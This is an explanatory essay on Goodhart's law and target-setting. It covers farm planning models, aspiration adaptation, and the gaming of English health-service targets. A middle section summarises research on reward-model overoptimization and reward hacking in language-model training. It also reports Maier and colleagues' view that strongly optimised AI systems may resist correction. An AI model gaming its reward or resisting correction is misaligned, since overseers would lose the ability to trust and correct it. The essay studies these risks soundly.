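No plan can really earn £24,000, because the target was set at 80% of an optimum that the model overestimates. With the correct profits, the target would have been £16,000. The £24,000 target also excludes the best plan, planting only y, because the model predicts a profit of only £20,000 for it.

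A target set at the farmer's need of £18,000 allows the best plan but does not single it out, because it also allows (60, 0), which leaves 40 acres idle and actually earns £10,800. The farmer could avoid such plans by using all the land, since every plan that does so actually earns at least £18,000.

Noise causes a similar problem when the target is a share of the estimated optimum. If ten projects are each worth 50 and their estimates have normal noise with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate averages 65.4. A target of 80% of that is about 52, more than any of the projects will deliver.

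The advantage of a share of the optimum is that it still works if the model overestimates every crop's profit by the same percentage. The target is then too high by that percentage as well, so each acceptable plan still earns at least 80% of the best possible profit. With a target based on need, the errors don't cancel. If both crops earned a third less than predicted, planting only y would still appear to meet the need of £18,000 but would earn about £13,300.

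Saday and colleagues suggest that a planner could set the target as a percentage of the best expected reward under the assumed distribution. In their insulin example, however, the target comes from the range of blood glucose that doctors consider safe, which does not depend on how accurately the patient estimates the carbohydrates in a meal. *Utility-Probability Duality* instead calculates an "aspiration equivalent" from the decision maker's utility function and the probabilities of the outcomes, so an error in those probabilities would also change the target.

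A target based on past performance is one that somebody has already achieved. Comparing past results with the model's predictions can also reveal a faulty model. For last year's plan, the farmer's model predicts £25,000, which is £6,000 more than the farm earned. One bad harvest could explain the gap, but similar gaps over several years would strongly suggest an error in the model.

A record can also reflect luck. If conditions stay the same, next year's profit has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating the best of the last ten years. An average year is a more realistic target.

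### Targets out of reach

With a profit target of £30,000 or more, minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising predicted profit, so the farmer plants only x and earns £18,000. This happens whether the target came from ambition or from a real debt of £35,000.

A rule that minimises fragility gives no answer if the target is above the model's optimum, because every option then has infinite fragility.

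### Targets that rise with success

Simon expected the aspiration level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) turns this into a formula for the *improvement* a manager expects from a new option:

new target = α × latest change in performance + (1 − α) × old target,

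where α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adjustment. Suppose α is 0.5 and the target starts at zero. If performance rises by 4 points, the target becomes 2. If performance then falls by 6, the target becomes −2, and the manager will accept an option that is expected to make things slightly worse. A manager who accepted only improvements could never do that, even when a small loss was the way to something better.

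The economists Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann published a version for several goals in 1962, which Selten presented in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996). *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011), a later lecture, argues that people cannot make fully consistent judgements of utility and probability, because checking a large set of them for consistency takes too much computation. Selten's decision maker doesn't need these judgements. Each goal has a scale of possible levels, and the decision maker ranks the goals by urgency.

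1. Start with the levels from the previous period.
2. If some plan can reach them all, raise the most urgent goal by one step. If no plan can reach the new combination, try raising the next most urgent goal instead.
3. If no plan can reach the starting levels, lower one goal step by step until a plan can, and then return to step 2.
4. Stop when no goal can go any higher, and carry out the plan.

Suppose the farmer starts with a profit goal of £22,000 and a pollution limit of 200 units, treats profit as more urgent, and moves in steps of £1,000 and 20 units. In the model, profits of £23,000, £24,000 and £25,000 are possible within the limit, but £26,000 is not, and the farmer cannot tighten the limit to 180 units and still make £25,000. The procedure therefore ends with 50 acres of each crop, which also maximises predicted profit within the original limit.

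Selten's procedure doesn't put a price on pollution, but it still pushes the goals as far as the model allows. The farmer will earn £19,000 from this plan, not £25,000. In Selten's experiments, by contrast, the software correctly showed participants which goals they could reach.

In one experiment, participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods, choosing their own goals from a list that included profit, quality and brand awareness. Those who more often chose goals covering all three tended to earn more. One participant who did so in every period earned over 94% of the profit achievable by exact calculation. Someone who watches only current profit can raise it by neglecting quality, but will lose customers later. The link between goals and earnings is only a correlation, and people who understood the task better may have both chosen better goals and made better decisions.

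#### Past the turning point

A target that rises after every success will pass the turning point if success means only a higher proxy score. In the earlier example of a school with ten teaching hours a week, the true benefit was highest with five hours on the tested subject, which gave a test result of 2.24. Suppose the school starts with a target of 2.0, raises it by 0.2 after each success, and gives all remaining hours to the untested subject. Its third target, 2.4, is past the turning point.

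| Year | Target | Hours on tested subject | Test result | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.20 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.40 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 2.60 | 4.40 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.80 | 4.27 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The school passes the turning point in the third year but doesn't miss its target until the seventh, when it does what a maximiser would have done at the start. If it lowers the target by 0.2 after each failure, it then alternates between the last two rows. The school can learn from a failure that the test result can go no higher, but not that the pupils are worse off.

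Selten's other experiment shows how a run of successes can mislead people. Participants managed a financial institution and knew that a crisis was very likely at some point, but not how many borrowers would default in one. Some set goals, such as the highest default rate the institution should be able to survive. Others decided only how much to borrow and invest. While no crisis came, those who set no goals took on more and more risk, although they had learned nothing about a crisis from the quiet periods. Those who set goals kept their risk more level.

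### Whether anyone can find the turning point in advance

The school could have stopped in time if it had known roughly where the turning point was, because any target from 2.0 to 2.4 gives nearly the same benefit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this point beforehand for general-purpose AI systems.

1. Training does not produce a system that fully satisfies its stated objective. The system can represent only some of the possible solutions, it learns from limited data, and training stops before finding the best solution.
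2. The stated objective is itself a proxy. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and are sometimes inconsistent, so nobody can write them down as an exact formula.
3. The effect of optimising harder depends on the gap between the proxy and the true objective, and especially on how common extreme gaps are compared with extreme values of the true objective.
4. Without a formula for the true objective, developers cannot know how common extreme gaps are. They therefore cannot tell in advance whether further optimisation will become harmful, or when.
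5. The proxy for a general-purpose system leaves many features unconstrained, and the gap can grow through any of them. Serious harm under continued optimisation is therefore a plausible default.
6. Developers should limit optimisation, either by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the system can represent.

Maier and colleagues also think it would be dangerous to continue optimising until performance declines. They expect strongly optimised systems to resist correction, so developers might be unable to go back.

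The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they would be true even if the gap were tiny. The third relies on mathematical results for particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. The fifth is less secure because, in Majka and El-Mhamdi's weak case, extreme errors limit what selection can achieve but do not drive the goal to its minimum.

The fourth step is the most important, but the inference from "nobody can write a formula" to "nobody can know" is too quick. A parent can recognise a poor education without a formula for a good one, and enough such judgements would reveal a good deal about the gap. But people mostly judge ordinary results, and those judgements reveal little about the rare, extreme results that matter in step 3. The conclusion is therefore plausible for a system that will face situations nobody has judged.

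Developers also cannot tell whether the proposed safety margin is wide enough if they don't know where the turning point is. They could set a limit close to behaviour they have already checked, but they would then be relying on those checks rather than on an estimate of the turning point.

### Checking against a better measure

In a narrow task, a decision maker can often get a better measure and use it on a few cases. A school, for example, could pay outside examiners to assess a few pupils in every subject. Khalaf and colleagues take a similar approach with language models in HedgeTune, which finds the turning point from a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores.

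For best-of-N selection, a single set of scored responses can cover every value of N. Suppose a response outscores a share u of all responses on the proxy. Best-of-N is then

N × uᴺ⁻¹

times as likely to return it as a single random draw would be. An analyst can weight each true score by this factor, average the results, and see at which N the average peaks.

The estimate becomes less reliable as N grows, because a few top-scoring responses receive most of the weight. With M responses, the estimate is about as precise as a simple average of M(2N − 1)/N² of them. For M = 1,000, that is 190 responses when N is 10 but only 20 when N is 100. Finding a late turning point therefore takes many more true scores than finding an early one.

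#### Training to a proxy point

*Best-of-N* leaves the model unchanged, but researchers have also tried to stop at the turning point when training a model on proxy scores. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) to a proxy that combines several scores.

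They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely a reply's wording matched that of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety as the true objective. In ten training runs, each using one proxy alone, the true score rose and then fell. They called the proxy level at which this decline began the *proxy point*.

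The two proxies were correlated, so Moskovitz and colleagues also fitted a surface to the true scores as a function of both. The surface peaked at a different pair of levels from the two proxy points found separately, and training to the levels at this peak worked better. A planner with several goals therefore cannot safely set each target independently.

They then compared several ways of using these levels. The two best methods kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each proxy either to equal its proxy point or to be at least that high. Both did better than ordinary training on a weighted sum of the proxies. Maximising that sum with the proxy points as upper limits did less well, apparently because training was unstable.

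Moving the targets 10% in either direction gave a worse result. With lower targets, the true score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With higher targets, training pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful. Moskovitz and colleagues also showed that a search procedure could adjust the targets during a single run, which saved computation, although in one example it settled on a local peak.

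A later test on larger models was less encouraging. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model using proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter scoring model as the true objective. Holding training to a proxy point kept the proxy score near its target, but the true score kept changing. Responses with the same proxy score can differ greatly in quality, so training can keep shifting from one kind of response to another while the proxy score stays near its target.

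Dai and colleagues traced much of the problem to unfamiliar responses. They classed a response as familiar if the proxy's training data made every word or word fragment in it possible at the point where it appeared. The proxy agreed with the true objective 75.91% of the time when comparing familiar responses, but only 58.10% of the time when comparing unfamiliar ones, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Unfamiliar responses also became more common as training went on.

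Dai and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible value to unfamiliar continuations and leaves the values of familiar ones unchanged. In their main experiments, the true score kept rising along with the proxy. But the proxy was still wrong about almost a quarter of familiar comparisons, and the method does not correct those errors. The true score again came from a model, and they note that human judgements vary more.

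The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists early stopping as a current method, in which developers monitor training for signs that the proxy is becoming unreliable. It also describes harm from aggressively optimising an imperfect proxy as inevitable. That is too strong, because some imperfect proxies, such as one with a constant error, have no point beyond which further optimisation does harm.

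### A procedure for setting a target

Where a need exists and someone can check results, a decision maker can set a target in four steps.

1. *Take the target from the need.* The farmer should write down £18,000 before looking at the model's optimum, because £18,000 will seem unambitious beside £30,000.
2. *Compare it with the model's optimum.* If the target is at or above the optimum, aiming for it means maximising. The farmer should then look for other options, such as renting out land, or find a way to need less.
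3. *Check that the proxy has been tested there.* The farmer should compare predictions with results for similar plans. A similar score is not enough, since (60, 0) and (0, 90) both have a predicted profit of £18,000, but last year's mixed planting is a poor test of either.
4. *Check again when conditions change.* New prices, a new crop or a higher target can all lead to plans unlike those the farmer has tried.

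The third step can go wrong if the farmer corrects the total without finding the cause of the error. Last year's profit was 24% below the prediction, so the farmer might require a predicted profit of about £23,700, hoping to receive £18,000. But the error is entirely in the figure for x, and the higher target would exclude the best plan, which is to plant only y. Separate accounts for each crop would show which figure was wrong.

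Suppose the rent then rises and the farmer needs £21,000. The uncorrected model still predicts that many plans will earn that much, although none can earn more than £20,000. A farmer who has checked the figure for x will know to look for other income before planting.

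## Targets set for people who can game them

The error in the farmer's figure for crop x does not depend on the target the farmer chooses. But when an employer or a government judges people by a score, those people can create the error themselves by *gaming* the score, which means raising it in a way that does not serve the true objective. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

### A bonus for reaching 100

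Suppose an employer pays a bonus of 8 to anyone who scores at least 100. Each extra point takes an employee 2 units of effort through real improvement, or 1 through gaming.

An employee at 95 needs five more points to earn the bonus of 8. Gaming the measure would cost 5, for a gain of 3, while real improvement would cost 10, so the employee games the measure. An employee at 80 would have to spend at least 20 to earn the same bonus, and so does nothing. In general, anyone less than 8 points short of the target will game the measure, and anyone further away will do nothing. If gaming were impossible, those less than 4 points short would improve.

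Suppose the employer pays 1.5 for every point instead. An employee then gains 0.5 from each gamed point at any score, so everyone games every point they can. Real improvement still costs more than it earns. The table compares the two schemes for twenty employees, one at each score from 80 to 99, who can each game up to 10 points.

| Scheme | Employees who game | Points gamed | Paid for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
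| Bonus of 8 at a score of 100 | 7 | 28 | 56 |
| 1.5 per point | 20 | 200 | 300 |

The target limits the amount of gaming and concentrates it among employees just below the threshold, but it also hides which of them are better. The seven employees with true scores from 93 to 99 all report 100, leaving no reported scores in that range. Under payment per point, every reported score is 10 points too high but the order is still correct, although it might be wrong if some employees could game more than others.

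The model counts only the employee's own effort. If employees game the target by taking time from unmeasured work, the harm to patients or customers could be far greater than 1 per point.

### Slipping back and holding back

A target can also reduce the effort of people who have already passed it. Suppose the target is 100, and an employee who scores 110 spends 2 units of effort on each point above it. Letting the score fall to 100 saves 20 units of effort and keeps the bonus. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) uses the term *threshold effects* for both this slackening above the target and the extra pressure below it. Together, they pull results towards the target from both sides.

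New York taxi drivers offer an example, although they set their own targets. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) cites a study which found that most drivers aimed to earn twice the daily cost of renting the cab. On rainy days they reached that sum sooner and went home when customers most needed them. They could have earned more in fewer hours by working longer on busy days and stopping earlier on quiet ones.

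An employer might base each employee's target on that person's past results. This creates the *ratchet effect*, in which people hold back because a good result this year would make next year's target harder. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as almost universal in economic planning.

A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a factory manager receives £100 for each unit of output above the target, and the planners set

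new target = α × this year's output + (1 − α) × old target.

If α is 0.5, one extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. These increases add up to one whole unit, so a manager who stays long enough loses £100 in later bonuses. The extra unit is worth producing only because the £100 comes first. For a manager who discounts future money at a rate r per year, its net value is

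£100 × r / (r + α).

With r at 10%, this is about £17. The manager will therefore not produce the unit if it takes more than £17 worth of effort, whereas a manager about to retire would put in up to £100 worth.

Soviet planners constantly faced this problem. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They also cite a study that found clear ratchet effects in British health-care cost targets in the 1990s.

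More recent evidence suggests that private firms may avoid the problem. *The Ratchet Effect* uses nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Firms raised targets after good results, but managers who had done well found the next year's target easier. Their targets seem to have risen less than their prospects improved. This pattern was stronger where firms could credibly commit to long-term arrangements. A rising target therefore does not by itself show that people have a reason to hold back.

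Bevan and Hood point out that it is hard to fix threshold effects and the ratchet effect at the same time. Basing targets on each unit's own past performance reduces threshold effects but strengthens the ratchet effect, while setting one target for everyone does the opposite.

### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 England's Department of Health published an annual star rating for each public health-care organisation, or *trust*, based on a common set of about 50 kinds of targets. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", poor ratings brought bad publicity and put managers at risk of dismissal.

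Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became central to their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

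Some of this was gaming. An official inspection body found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In honest records, the number of calls tails off gradually as response times lengthen. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified times of between eight and nine minutes. The bonus model predicts this pattern. The share of emergency calls that trusts counted as life-threatening also varied, from under 10% to over 50%.

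Emergency departments found several ways to meet their targets. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. Another target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. The extra staff helped patients, but only during that period.

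Patient surveys suggest that the official figures were too high but that part of the improvement was real. In 2004–05, trusts reported that 96% of patients left emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. That was up from 69% two years earlier.

The most serious harm came from *output distortion*, the neglect of work that the targets don't cover. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years, and probably more did. The school that gave up an untested subject for a tested one is another example of output distortion.

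Bevan and Hood estimate from the available studies that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed the targets. They conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the trusts being assessed.

### The comparison with Scotland

Scotland had a very similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) uses Scotland as a comparison for one part of the policy, the limit on waits for non-emergency hospital treatment. England's limit was 18 months in March 2001, and the government planned to cut it in steps to six months by the end of 2005.

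They compared waits in the two years before Scotland gained control of its health policy in 1999 with waits in the four years starting in 2000–01. Subtracting the change in Scotland from the change in England removes anything that affected both countries equally. On this measure, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which nine in ten patients do not exceed, by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day.

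These figures are relative to Scotland, and in the regression more than half of each gap comes from waits lengthening there. The gaps can still reflect a real effect of the targets, because long waits also grew in Wales and Northern Ireland and would probably have grown in England without the targets. A companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), also found that the share of patients waiting more than six, nine or twelve months fell relative to Scotland, though the size of the fall depended on whether the data were published or unpublished.

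Propper and colleagues then looked for signs that hospitals had achieved this at other patients' expense.

| Possible side effect | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Fewer non-emergency patients treated | Admissions rose by 11% |
| Fewer emergency patients admitted | No significant change |
| Patients sent home sooner | No significant change |
| More deaths within 30 days of admission | Fell by 0.33 percentage points |
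| More deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack | Fell by 2.1 percentage points |

Propper and colleagues did find some manipulation. Hospitals could suspend patients from the waiting list, for instance as medically unready, or remove them, and neither group counted towards the target. Suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by almost 3% for each additional percentage point of waiting patients who would breach the limit unless treated that quarter. The researchers think this was either better management of the lists or too limited to affect overall outcomes, but they acknowledge that their quality measures cover only patients who received treatment. Patients whom hospitals wrongly removed from the list may never have been treated.

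This study can be reconciled with Bevan and Hood's. The Scottish comparison is good evidence that hospitals treated more people sooner, but it does not cover ambulances or the four-hour target, where Bevan and Hood found most of the falsified or contrived results. Patients who went blind would also not show up in death rates. Bevan later argued in a *British Medical Journal* debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), that targets had brought real improvements in care.

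The timetable may have reduced gaming. The Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes the successive cuts in the waiting limit as a "ratcheting effect", but the government had announced them in advance, so a hospital could not win an easier target by holding back. Propper and colleagues add that letting patients wait until just under the limit was of little use when the limit would be three months shorter the next year. A published timetable therefore weakens both the incentive to hold back and the crowding just under the limit, provided that the government sticks to it.

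### Have goals gone wild?

Management researchers have had a similar argument about goals in general. In hundreds of experiments, people performed better with a specific, challenging goal than when told to do their best. Ordóñez and colleagues accept this finding but argue that researchers have largely ignored the harm goals can do.

Some of their evidence comes from business disasters. In the early 1990s the retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary work. Ford aimed to build a car, the Pinto, weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000 by 1970. To meet the deadline, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had done, and the car could catch fire when hit.

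They also cite experiments.

- Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both grammar and content than those with a goal for only one of the two.
- Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma found that people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially when they had just missed the goal.
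- Richard Larrick, Chip Heath and George Wu found that such goals led people to choose riskier gambles, as the theatre manager did with a target of £80,000.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had done much of the research on goal-setting, replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). According to the rejoinder by Ordóñez and colleagues, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Locke and Latham objected that the case rested largely on anecdotes. They accepted the cheating experiment but asked, "is this a typical finding?" They also noted that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

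Ordóñez and colleagues answer that the finding is not typical because most experiments on goals give participants no chance to cheat, take unhealthy risks or neglect other work. This is a strong reply, because even hundreds of experiments do not show that harm is rare if they measure only the task with the goal and so cannot detect harm elsewhere.

But the complaint about anecdotes is also fair. Sears and Ford are well known because their goals ended badly, and a collection of such cases cannot show how often goals do harm. The health-service research is more informative than the other evidence because it includes a comparison group and outcomes other than the target. It found large benefits and some gaming, in a setting where almost everyone agreed that waits were too long.

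### Making gaming harder

#### Audits

Suppose the employer in the bonus model catches a quarter of those who game, withholds their bonus and fines them 8. An employee who is d points short can then expect to gain

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 − d = 4 − d

from gaming, and 8 − 2d from real improvement. Improvement is better for anyone less than 4 points short, and nobody further away gains from either. Among the twenty employees, three now improve and none games.

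The number reporting a score of 100 falls from seven to three, so the figures look worse although true performance is better. A government that has promised better figures may therefore prefer not to check them closely. Bevan and Hood suspect this happened in England. Auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

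#### Keeping people guessing

Bevan and Hood also recommend that an authority publish its procedures in advance and its measurements afterwards, but not reveal beforehand exactly what it will measure. They compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on or what speed triggers them.

The effect of concealment depends on what the authority conceals. Hiding the threshold spreads the incentive over a range of scores but does not favour honest effort over gaming. Suppose the hidden threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 110. Within that range, each extra point raises the chance of winning the bonus of 8 by one-twentieth, so a point is worth 0.4, which is too little to make anyone game the measure or improve. Raising the bonus to 30 makes each point worth 1.5, the same as under payment per point, and everyone within the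 range starts gaming again.

Hiding the *measure* works better. Suppose the employer will pick one of four measures at random. Real improvement raises all four and takes 2 units of effort per point, while gaming raises only one at a time. Gaming all four takes 4 units per point, and gaming one has only a one in four chance of raising the measure the employer picks. Every employee less than 4 points short of the target now makes real improvements. But if all four measures rely on a record that the employee can falsify, one falsification raises them all, and hiding the measure no longer prevents gaming.

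Bevan and Hood did not test their proposal, and they admit that no remedy would eliminate gaming. They also suggest unannounced visits and direct contact with staff and patients, since people who work in a failing unit often know it is failing and may tell a visitor.

#### Several targets

The same calculation supports using several measures of the *same* achievement and requiring a good result on all of them. But when the targets are for different achievements, people may neglect one to meet another. In an experiment by Stephen Gilliland and Ronald Landis, participants choosing stocks had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal.

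Adding targets also does not guarantee that they cover the important things. The star ratings were based on about 50 kinds of targets, yet a study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of that care. Bevan and Hood cite a theoretical result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent significant distortion when important parts of the work go unmeasured.

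Propper and colleagues note that, in theory, the best contract in that situation may have very weak incentives. Cutting the bonus from 8 to 2 in the original model reduces gaming from 28 points to 1. But if audits had already stopped the gaming, the same cut would remove the three honest employees' reason to improve.
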